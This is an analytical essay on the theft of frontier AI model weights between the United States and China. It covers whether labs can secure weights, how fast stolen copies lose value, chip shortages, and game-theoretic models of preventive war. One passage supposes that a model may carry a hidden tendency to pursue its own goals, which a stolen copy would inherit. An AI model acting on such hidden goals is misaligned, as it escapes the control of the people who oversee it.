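Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay far enough ahead of China in AI to win. Once its victory was clear, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thought China would accept because it would have no better option. He considered a treaty made before then too fragile, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

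tlevin wanted security mainly to buy time for safety work and negotiation, and wanted openness alongside it. If a developer had a model that could lead to far stronger ones within about a year, the public should know that it existed and see at least a redacted version of the safety case, the developer's argument that the model is safe. Without that openness, tlevin worried, X might use its extra months to grab power in secret. Arnold also values openness and has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he thinks disclosure rules cannot stop spies. His main concern is that China might overtake the United States, though he doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary.

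Katzke and Futerman would prefer that no state raced. They treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table appears to swap these two figures). If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected value of 10*p* and racing has an expected value of 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. On these figures cooperation requires little trust, but a government that believed its rival had just stolen an automated AI researcher might well put *p* below that level.

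The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise faults Aschenbrenner for neglecting the option of a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

Even people who want security for the sake of safety have to consider how much it would slow research. Aschenbrenner argued that a country whose research ran at 90% of full speed would be far better off than one that lost its whole advantage to theft. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, protection against a determined state would slow research a lot, including safety research. The middle column of the corrected table gives a rough idea of how much slowing X could tolerate. If security slowed all of X's work by a quarter, X would do 16.5 months' worth of work in its 22 months. The two steps would take 8 of those, leaving 8.5 for safety, compared with 2 after a theft. Security would have to slow X by more than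 half to leave as little time for safety as the theft would.

That calculation assumes that the security works, that X spends the extra time on safety, and that Y lets X do so. Aschenbrenner expected a clear American lead to bring China to the negotiating table, but Katzke and Futerman think it might prompt China to attack.

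## How much of a lead a theft would remove

Theft would bring the rival close to the leader only under some conditions, though both camps assume this outcome. Under other conditions, the rival would gain a few months at most, or a model it could hardly run.

### Whether companies can prevent theft

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think that companies cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees that an attacker needs to succeed only once and may have an enormous budget. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. He also accepts that a company can't adopt security that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a competitor. Writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5, he expected that the measures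 companies could accept would not stop a capable state from stealing the very powerful systems he thought were coming.

Brundage disagrees with the doomers about what to protect. He would concentrate on the weights and give up on protecting most research ideas, which an employee can remember and pass on in a sentence or two. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even inside the company, because people can use a model without handling its files. A data centre could therefore let questions and answers through while making it very hard for anyone to move the weights out. Brundage wants governments to help pay for the research, since some of the hardware protections he wants did not yet work for full-size commercial models.

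He points out that states keep nuclear weapons both secure and ready for use, and that the organisations behind secure internet traffic routinely protect cryptographic keys that would be worth billions to a thief. Neither comparison is very close. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, unlike stealing a warhead, and a popular model has to run on many thousands of chips, whereas a key can stay in a single vault. The comparisons show that determined owners can protect something valuable while using it, but not that AI companies will manage it soon.

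The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brundage shares Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about current security, but is optimistic about what sustained investment could achieve. He also wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it, which is a lower bar than preventing all theft. Meeting that bar might be enough against a rival that could build a similar model, but not against one that couldn't build it in time however much it spent.

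For now, it is reasonable to expect at least one successful theft, but expecting a rival to steal every important model for years requires much more confidence. If each attempt independently had an 80% chance of success, four in a row would succeed only about 41% of the time.

### How quickly a copy goes out of date

A stolen model is a snapshot of the leader's work on the day of the theft. Suppose a rival relies on theft alone, steals the leader's newest model every six months, and takes two months to get each copy running at scale. Each copy is two months behind when it comes into use and eight months behind when the next one replaces it, so the rival trails by an average of five months.

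That is only modestly better than what China already achieves. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter article from December 2026, adds about two months to account for unreleased American models. On that estimate, regular theft of even unreleased models would cut the average gap from about nine months to five. A thief whose own research improved each copy at half the leader's pace would be five months behind, instead of eight, when the next copy arrived.

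Security that stops only some thefts can still make a large difference. If the thief tried every six months and half its attempts failed at random, its latest copy would be 11 months behind on average, compared with nine months for the models it could build without stealing. If a fifth failed, the average would be six and a half months. A thief with its own models could switch to those whenever its latest copy fell more than nine months behind. With half its attempts failing, it would then be about seven months behind on average, so stealing would gain it two months instead of the four it would gain if every attempt succeeded.

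The value of theft also depends on how much the rival is already copying by other means. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes about half of that lead, according to ChinaTalk. American companies have been trying to block distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence indicates that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The Chinese developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because of such safeguards, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

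If distillation ended and the lead returned to 13 months, the same programme of theft would remove about eight months of it instead of four. Ending distillation would therefore give a rival more reason to steal the weights.

### Why a limit in months is not a limit in capability

The same lag leaves the thief further behind when AI improves faster, as with the numbered capability levels earlier. The table shows how many times more capable the leader's model would be than the thief's copy at two speeds of progress. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and "capability" stands for any quantity that grows by doubling.

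| Age of the thief's copy | Capability doubles every four months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 5 months | 2.4 times | 32 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 256 times |

With monthly doubling, the two months of deployment alone put the thief behind by a factor of four. The thief could keep the gap that small only by stealing each new version as soon as it existed.

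In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney likewise treats the size of the gap as more important than who reaches superintelligence first. Delaney adds that a large lead might never appear if the laggard could keep stealing models deep into an intelligence explosion.

That would take very frequent theft just when the leader had most reason to tighten security. Quicker deployment would help the thief, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI systems may supply the expertise needed to host a stolen model. If deployment took two weeks instead of two months, a fresh copy would be behind by a factor of only 1.4, even with monthly doubling.

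It is hard to say how close the world is to the faster column. Anthropic says AI increasingly helps to train new models and expects a period of great acceleration, but it says this while arguing for policies that would hold back its Chinese competitors. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese company DeepSeek had in total. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, by its own measurements. This shows how seriously the company takes automated research, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much faster the research now goes.

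### What a thief can do with fewer chips

The thief gets the whole model but none of the leader's chips. If it has a fifth as many chips as the leader, it can run about a fifth as many copies of the same model and a fifth as many experiments. For this reason, tlevin assumed that country Y would need five times as long as country X for each step.

China probably has less than a fifth of America's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by ownership and estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading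 American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. At that ratio, the thief in the example would run about 6,000 copies.

Chinese factories cannot soon make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Transformer reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000.

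Two Chinese companies have already been in something like the thief's position, with the weights of a strong model but too few chips to run it well. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and within days had to acknowledge complaints that it was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. An intelligence service with a stolen model would not need to serve millions of customers, so a chip shortage would hurt it less, but it would still need a great many chips to use the model as an automated research workforce.

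A government could get around some of this by combining its chips in a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power available to one project matters more than the national total, and that American chips are spread among many companies. At the time of writing, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. A Chinese national project that gathered most of the country's chips might therefore rival a large American company, although it would have to take those chips from other Chinese users.

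A shortage of chips may also set a laboratory back less than tlevin assumed. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more computing power, so a laboratory that loses a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. The Institute for Progress equates a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, with a 13-month lead. At that rate, each doubling adds a little over three months, and a fivefold advantage would give a lead of seven or eight months. But that rate comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Once AI systems do it, the amount of research a laboratory can do will also depend on how many chips it has to run them, so a shortage would probably set it back further.

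The United States is now trying to make China's chip shortage worse. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. That limit is low enough to cover large deployments of stolen models too. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it can use to train frontier models. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas chips.

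Nobody knows yet how strictly the United States will enforce the rule, but enforcement matters because rented foreign chips account for more than two-fifths of the growth the Institute for Progress expects in China's computing power by the end of 2027. The institute expects the total to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report relaying figures from the South China Morning Post. ChinaTalk also asks whether Chinese laboratories will respond by trying harder to steal weights. They might, but with fewer chips they would get less out of each stolen model.

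Whether a thief could overtake the leader also depends on chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that copying mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and changes the competition only if it helps poorer laboratories much more than richer ones. Theft meets that condition, because the leader gains nothing from a model it already has. But to get ahead, the thief would have to improve the model faster than the leader does, which is difficult with far fewer chips.

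### From a model to an army or an economy

Armed forces take time to absorb a new technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer from Ding and Dafoe's doubts about quick military dominance that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. AI may not speed up production of these weapons much as long as robotics advances slowly.

The tank is an older example. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, and the Treaty of Versailles then barred Germany from having any. Yet in 1940 Germany used them far more effectively than France, which had at least as many. Germany's advantage came largely from organisation, training and radio communication, which a country did not gain just by having tanks.

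Slow adoption reduces the value of a lead in models, and so the value of stealing a model. Suppose the leader needs three years to put a model to full military use, and a thief obtains it five months after the leader does. If both armies adopt at the same speed, the thief is five months behind in the field. If the thief's army needs only two years, it is seven months ahead, and if it needs four, it is 17 months behind. A one-year difference in adoption outweighs the four months that regular theft would save China on the estimate above.

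Commercial use varies in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although their models are only some months behind. Revenue is a rough guide to use, since Chinese companies may charge less. Still, stealing a model would not give the thief the leader's customers.

Some uses of a stolen model need hardly any new equipment or organisation. A government could apply it to hacking, intelligence analysis or AI research as soon as it had the chips to run it. The slow adoption of tanks is no guide to these uses. Of these, AI research could widen the gap fastest. Still, Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could easily overcome nuclear deterrence. States can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack that destroyed most of an arsenal could still leave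 dozens of warheads for retaliation. Even an enormous lead in software may therefore not let one state dominate another.

### When theft would make rivals nearly equal

A thief would nearly match the leader only if it stole almost every important model, including unreleased ones, and deployed each within weeks. It would also need a comparable number of chips in one project, and AI progress would have to be slow enough that a few weeks' delay did not matter. None of these conditions clearly holds for China today, though a national project could bring it closer on chips.

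If AI progress continues at about its present pace, regular theft would probably narrow the gap between the United States and China. China's average lag might fall from nine months to five, or to about seven if half the attempts failed, and China would still run far fewer copies than the United States. Theft would change almost nothing if the stolen model was little better than the thief's own, or if the thief meant to use it in weapons that take years to build.

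A single theft just before an intelligence explosion, the case Aschenbrenner feared, could leave the thief only weeks behind the leader once its copy was running. The leader's larger stock of chips would then start to widen the gap again, and without another theft the thief would grow relatively weaker every month. A thief that meant to use its copy against the leader would therefore have to act early.

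## Whether equal power or unequal power keeps the peace

Even if theft let a rival catch up with the leader, war would not necessarily become less likely. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether equal power keeps rivals from fighting, and many of the same arguments recur in the debate over stolen AI.

### Two theories of power and war

Balance-of-power theorists think equal power keeps the peace because neither side can expect an easy victory. Some of them are describing a world of many states, which can band together against any state that tries to dominate. Others, such as John Mearsheimer, also apply the idea to two great powers. Quincy Wright thought two powers would be very unstable unless they were nearly equal or had frontiers that were far apart or hard to cross. On Wright's view, the ocean between the United States and China favors stability, but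 it doesn't stop an AI that breaks into networks.

A. F. K. Organski argued instead in *World Politics* (1958) that unequal power keeps the peace, because a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting and a much weaker one would be foolish to fight. The danger comes when a challenger both dislikes the existing order and draws level with the state that leads it. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed this idea, known as power-transition theory, in *The War Ledger* (1980). Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914 is the usual example of a transition that led to war, while the United States overtook Britain peacefully in the same period.

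If theft equalized the two countries' power, balance-of-power theorists would expect war to become less likely, while power-transition theorists would expect it to become more likely, at least if the thief was dissatisfied with the international order.

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) explained why neither theory is obviously right. When a state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival knows this and demands more. Organski's argument relies on the first effect and the balance-of-power argument on the second, so Powell built a model of bargaining to find out how they combine.

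### Matching benefits to power

In Powell's model, two states bargain over how to divide benefits they both want, such as territory or influence over international rules. They take turns making offers, and the state receiving an offer can accept it, refuse it or attack. Let *q* be the share of the benefits that one state now holds, and *p* its power, which Powell defines as its chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything. War would harm both states, and neither knows exactly how much it would harm the other.

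A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its present share. In the simplest version, this means *p* minus its cost of war is greater than *q*. Only one of the two states can be dissatisfied at a time. If the satisfied state knew the other's cost, it would offer just enough to prevent an attack, and war would never happen. Since it doesn't know, it must weigh the risk of war if it offers too little against the loss from conceding more than necessary.

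Suppose a state has 30% of the benefits and 30% of the power, so it has nothing to gain by fighting. Its power then rises to 50% while its benefits stay the same. In Powell's worked case, the state's losses from fighting are expressed as a fraction of everything at stake, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the state gets no better offer, it will attack whenever those losses are below 0.2, so there is a 20% chance of war.

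The other state's best choice depends on its own cost of war. If that cost is 0.4, it does best to concede nothing and accept a 20% risk of war. If it is 0.8, it does best to increase the rising state's share to 40%, which halves the risk. Averaged over all possible costs, the chance of war is 16%.

In general, if *d* is the gap between a state's power and its share of the benefits, the chance of war is *d* − *d*² for gaps of up to one half and 25% for larger gaps. The table applies this formula to a state that holds 30% of the benefits.

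| The state's power | Gap between power and benefits | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points | 16% |
| 30% | None | 0% |
| 40% | 10 points | 9% |
| 50% | 20 points | 16% |
| 70% | 40 points | 24% |

In the top row, the danger comes from the other state, which has 90% of the power but only 70% of the benefits. Equal power is safest only if the benefits are equal too. In the example, dividing the benefits evenly would bring the risk back to zero.

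The exact percentages depend on Powell's assumption about costs. But the result that war is least likely when power matches benefits holds whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as neither state is risk-seeking.

So the same theft could make war more or less likely. Suppose a stolen model raises the laggard's chance of winning a war from 35% to 42%. If the laggard holds 45% of the benefits, the gap between its share and its chance of winning shrinks from ten points to three, and the chance of war falls from 9% to about 3%. If it holds only 30%, the gap grows from five points to 12, and the chance of war rises from about 5% to 11%. In the first case, the division of benefits matched the balance of power until the leader's AI shifted that balance, and theft partly restores it. In the second, the laggard already had a smaller share than its strength justified, and theft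 makes it stronger.

It is hard to say which case describes the United States and China. China wants control of Taiwan and access to advanced chips, but a state can want more than it has without being able to win more by force. The United States might also have new demands if it were far ahead in AI. Powell admitted that he had no way to measure how much a state values what it has.

Concessions are also harder to make in AI than in Powell's model, which assumes that handing over benefits does not change who would win a war. If the United States relaxed its limits on chips, China would be more satisfied but also more powerful, so the gap between its power and its share of the benefits might not close. Concessions on tariffs or diplomatic status would add much less to China's power.

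The model omits other factors that matter for theft. Powell assumed that both states know *p*, which would not be true after a hidden theft. He also assumed that *p* stays fixed, so the model does not cover the danger of a sudden shift in *p*. Who attacks first makes no difference in the model, so it cannot be used to study crisis stability.

### What the statistics show

Researchers have tested the two theories on historical records and reached conflicting results. Powell cited studies that found equal power safer, studies that found it more dangerous, and one that found it safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. He suspected that these studies went wrong by ignoring how benefits were divided. If powerful states also tend to hold more benefits, a study that measures only power will give a misleading estimate of power's effect on the risk of war.

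*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992), the best-known study of pairs of states, gives power-transition theorists some support. It examined every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and compared conditions that might lead to war. Pairs were more likely to go to war if neither state was overwhelmingly stronger, even after allowing for the other conditions. But this condition ranked fifth in importance, behind being neighbours, having no alliance, and lacking advanced economies or democratic governments. The finding also has little bearing on the United States and China, since neither is overwhelmingly stronger now, and cutting China's lag from nine months to five would not change that.

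In a more recent exercise, power has only a small effect. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course in conflict research, uses data on militarized confrontations from 1816 to 2014. Its first result is that the stronger state in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation. Its coefficients imply that a state twice as strong as its rival has about 6% higher odds of starting one, and a state ten times as strong about 21% higher odds, whereas being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

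The chapter also finds that unequal pairs of states have fewer confrontations than equal pairs. Both this result and the first can be true, although the chapter treats them as contradictory because the first seems to favour balance-of-power theory and the second power-transition theory. Suppose that each state in an equal pair has a 2% chance of starting a confrontation, and that in an unequal pair the stronger state has a 2.5% chance and the weaker 0.5%. The stronger state is then the more likely aggressor, but the unequal pair has less conflict overall, about 3% against 4%. The comparison between pairs is more relevant to theft, and it weakly suggests that unequal power is safer, though the chapter calls both effects negligible.

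Like most research of this kind, the chapter measures power with an index that combines military spending, number of soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. The index doesn't include AI capability, so stealing frontier models would not in itself change a country's score. China had passed the United States on this index by the early 2000s, when few people would have called China the stronger power.

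Equality may not have caused the conflicts. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, noted that new states tend to appear in clusters. Neighbours that become independent together start out with similar strength, and the circumstances of their independence may also give them reasons to fight. Using data from 1816 to 2001, Gibler found that controlling for any one of several measures of those circumstances removed the statistical link between equality and militarized disputes. Gibler also found no link between equality and wars, and credited a colleague with observing that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

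Gibler also found that the relative power of most pairs of states barely changes over time. The record therefore includes many pairs that were always roughly equal but few that became equal quickly, as two rivals might through theft. A study that records only how equal two states are cannot separate the effect of equality from the effect of one side having just caught up, which is what power-transition theorists mainly worry about.

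The statistics give a weak reason to prefer unequal power and no good reason to expect theft to raise or lower the chance of war by much. They are a poor guide to a technology that could change a country's power much faster than steel production or population growth can.

### Equal models and unequal countries

Theft could give two countries equally good models while leaving the rest of their power unequal. The United States would still have far more AI chips than China, several thousand nuclear warheads to China's several hundred, and treaty allies across Europe and Asia. If these advantages would decide a war, a stolen model would hardly change *p*, and neither theory predicts much effect.

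But the remaining inequalities do not all favour the United States. China builds far more ships and would fight a war over Taiwan close to its own coast. If an American lead in AI was making up for those disadvantages, theft that made the two countries' models equal could give China the advantage in such a war. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly worried in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, even with equal AI, China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and combine them with its large industrial base to take a commanding lead.

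In balance-of-power theory, whether theft is stabilizing depends on each country's other sources of power. Theft that equalized the two sides' models would help to balance power only if the leader in AI was also the stronger side without AI.

### One AI power or several

Amodei preferred a unipolar world, in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models. He thought denying China millions of chips could achieve this at least temporarily, and that the lead might then last because AI can help build better AI. Aschenbrenner compared the American lead he wanted to the early nuclear age, when the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on the spread of weapons. American military power ultimately backed that bargain.

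Critics reply that reaching for dominance gives rivals a reason to join forces or attack, and that dominance achieves less than its supporters hope. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. If its lead in AI proved temporary, the United States might have to rely on force to keep its position. Supporters of a unipolar order can answer that AI far beyond human ability would give a state much more control than America had in the 1990s. That may be true, but the prospect of such control also gives China more reason to fear a unipolar order.

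Powell's model suggests that a unipolar order would be peaceful only if the stronger state were content with the benefits it already held, or if the weaker one accepted less. Aschenbrenner tries to meet the first condition by proposing that a victorious America leave China's internal affairs alone, but China would have to trust that promise after losing the power to enforce it.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz preferred a world of two great powers, because each can watch the other and respond to what it does. Some philosophers favour having several powerful AI systems for a different reason. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, relying on one leaves a 90% chance that no AI is on humanity's side. With many independent systems, some would probably be on humanity's side and could bargain or form alliances with the others. One objection is that the systems might fight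 one another, with people caught in between.

Theft is a bad way to get this variety. A stolen model is a copy, so if the original has a hidden tendency to pursue its own goals, the copy probably has it too. If two countries ran the same flawed model, either copy could cause a disaster, and neither country would have an independent AI to help counter it. The thief could retrain its copy, but might remove safeguards in the process.

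Whether more than one AI power could survive also depends on timing. Suppose the leader needs six months to prepare an attack that would disable its rival, and the rival, once it has a similar model, needs two months to prepare a defence. A rival nine months behind would be ready in month 11, too late. If regular theft cut its lag to five months, it would still be a month late, but with a lag of three months it would be ready in time, in month five. If preparing a defence takes longer than preparing an attack, even immediate theft would not save the rival.

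## Whether a sudden shift in power provokes attack

In Powell's model of power and benefits, each state's chance of winning a war is fixed. A growing AI lead would change that chance, and so would a theft that ended the lead early. A state that expects to become much weaker may attack even if it is content with what it has today and knows exactly what losses a war would bring.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

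James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why an expected shift in power can provoke an attack. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. If one state will soon be much stronger, it could promise to keep treating its rival as well as it does today, and both would gain if the rival believed it. But nothing would force the stronger state to keep its word, which is known as the commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, points out that both states know this in advance, so the rival can't rely on the promise even if the rising state means it. The declining state fights now because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime from a stronger rival, even if it doesn't expect an attack later.

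The rising state could try to prevent an attack by making concessions to its rival. If everything the two states have to divide today is not enough, it must promise the rest later. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break that promise. Its rival foresees this and attacks while it still has the strength to do so.

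### A condition for attack

Suppose two states divide one unit of benefits in every period, for ever, and each values the next period's benefits at *d* times today's. If they fight, the winner takes all the benefits from then on, and the war costs the declining state *C* and the rising state *R*. The rising state would win with probability *p* now and *q* from the next period on. (Here *q* no longer means a share of the benefits.)

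An attack now gives the declining state its chance of winning times the value of all the benefits, less the cost of war:

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*) − *C*

If it waits, it can get at most the whole unit in this period. From the next period, the rising state could get *q*/(1 − *d*) − *R* by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The most that the declining state can get by waiting is therefore:

1 + *d*[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *d*) + *R*]

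It attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

*dq* − *p* > (1 − *d*)(*C* + *dR*)

The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war. Let *d* be 0.9 and *C* and *R* both be 1. The benefits then total 10, war costs each state a tenth of that, and the threshold on the right is 0.19.

| Which state is rising | Its chance of winning, now and later | *dq* − *p* | Value to its rival of attacking | Most its rival can get by waiting | Does the rival attack? |
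|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leader, with no theft | 0.3, then 0.7 | 0.33 | 6 | 4.6 | Yes |
| AI leader, with its rise capped by theft | 0.3, then 0.5 | 0.15 | 6 | 6.4 | No |
| Laggard, lifted by theft | 0.2, then 0.5 | 0.25 | 7 | 6.4 | Yes |

Expected theft can therefore remove one motive for war and create another. A laggard that would have attacked a rising leader no longer needs to, because theft will stop the leader from getting far ahead. But a leader that is already far ahead may attack the laggard before theft makes them equal.

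Whether the leader attacks depends on how far ahead it already is. If theft would bring the two states level, the leader attacks only if its present chance of winning is above 74%. The laggard holds back unless the leader's chance of winning would still rise above about 54% after the theft.

The theft must also cap the leader's advantage before the leader can exploit it. In the example, if the leader had a 70% chance of winning for even one period before the theft, it could threaten war to get a settlement that reflected its temporary strength. The laggard would then be no better off than if the theft had never happened, so it would attack at the start.

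The speed of the laggard's rise also matters. Suppose the laggard's own research would take it from 20% to 50% in three equal steps. If it conceded everything in the meantime, waiting would be worth 7.08 to the leader, slightly more than the 7 the leader would get by attacking. The leader could therefore tolerate a slow rise to equality but not a sudden one. Theft can make the rise sudden, at least in hacking and intelligence work.

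### When theft is likely but uncertain

In the worked example, the theft is certain. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models the spread of a new military technology as uncertain. In any given period, a state's chance of acquiring the technology depends partly on its own technical ability and partly on its skill at espionage.

Let *a* be the leader's chance of winning a war while it alone has the technology, *b* its chance once both states have it, *c* each side's cost of war per period, and *t* the chance per period that the laggard gets the technology. Rearranged, Bas and Coe's condition for the leader to attack is:

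*t* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *a* + *c*) / [*d*(*a* − *b* − 2*c*)]

If *a* − *b* is no larger than 2*c*, the leader never attacks, because the war would cost more than the advantage is worth. If *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5 and the total cost of war is the same as before (*c* is 0.1), the leader attacks when the chance of theft is above one in three per period. Better security could therefore prevent this kind of war by lowering the chance of theft below a third.

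Bas and Coe also considered a case in which the rival's chance of success grows over time. The leader then prefers to wait, because it can put off the losses of war until its rival is close to success. The rival has reason to hide its progress, and may succeed before the leader expects it. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949.

Theft of weights probably fits this pattern less well than a bomb programme does. A government building a bomb must finish a series of large projects, and rivals can sometimes see them nearing completion. A spy, by contrast, can go from having none of the weights to having all of them in a day. If the chance of theft stays about the same from month to month, the leader gains nothing by waiting, so it either attacks soon after it gets its monopoly or doesn't attack at all.

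In Bas and Coe's model, the fear of a later war can also cause an earlier one. Suppose neither state has the AI yet, and the future leader has a 30% chance of winning a war now. Next period it will have the AI. The laggard then has a 60% chance of stealing a copy at once, which would make the two states equal. If the theft fails, the leader's chance of winning rises to 80%, and it will attack because the chance of a later theft is well above one in three.

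The laggard would expect only 1 from that war, compared with up to 6 after a successful theft. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.6 to the laggard, while attacking before the AI exists is worth 6. It would hold back only if it were about 91% sure of stealing the model immediately. If theft is likely but not nearly certain, both states have a reason to attack. This case is closer to what is known about the security of AI companies, since nobody can be 91% sure of stealing a particular model on time.

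### Muskets and the Six-Day War

Bas and Coe illustrated the leader's motive with the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes in the north got muskets from European traders before tribes further south did. They then began a series of wars that lasted almost 30 years. By some estimates, deaths and other losses from the wars reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes attacked because they expected the others to get muskets soon. That is plausible, but muskets also made raids much less dangerous for the attackers, so the northern tribes might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their monopoly.

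Bas and Coe use the Six-Day War of 1967 as an example of a war before either side had a deliverable nuclear weapon. Israel was much closer to one than Egypt, so Egypt had a reason to attack Israel's programme. Some historians think Israel took Egyptian troop movements for the start of such an attack and struck first, so that fear of a preventive attack led to a pre-emptive one. Other historians disagree, and Bas and Coe do not try to settle the question.

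They expect wars of this kind to be rare unless both states know what the technology will do. Egypt and Israel had seen other countries acquire nuclear weapons, but no government has seen what AGI does for a country's military power. It's not clear that this uncertainty makes governments more cautious. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted in Argentina, suggests that it could make the pressure to act especially strong but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

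### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war directly to AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted their four variables from the version that RAND published. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, relayed them, they are:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
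- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Expected theft could change the risk of attack in four ways. It makes an AI leader's advantage less durable, which reduces the laggard's fear. It also lets the laggard gain power suddenly, which increases the leader's fear. Preventive force is less effective once a stolen copy exists. Finally, a leader whose models a rival keeps stealing may become more convinced that the rival is hostile.

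Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for a preventive war and judged war unlikely in all of them. But they thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If they are right, expected theft reduces the laggard's fear of a monopoly, which is the less likely motive for war, but strengthens the leader's wish to keep its monopoly, which is the more likely one.

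The difference may arise partly because a state is strongest while it has a monopoly. In the worked example, a leader that already has the technology wins 80% of the time, while a laggard that attacks early wins 70%. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that a country with the only AGI might be able to defeat any rival, and so might attack before others caught up. These arguments rest on scenarios, since nobody has observed an AGI monopoly. Both kinds of war are also unlikely, so the difference between them may not matter much.

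According to the RAND version, the chance of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark concluded from this that telling politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, though keeping them uninformed also has obvious dangers. He also thought that slow adoption by armies and economies would reduce the risk, since a state that was behind would have time to catch up.

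### Nuclear weapons and the cost of attacking

In the worked example, each state's losses from war equaled only a tenth of the total value at stake. Losses from a nuclear war could be far greater. If they equaled half of that value for each state, the threshold for attack would be 0.95. The left side of the condition can never exceed 0.9, so no shift in power would be large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

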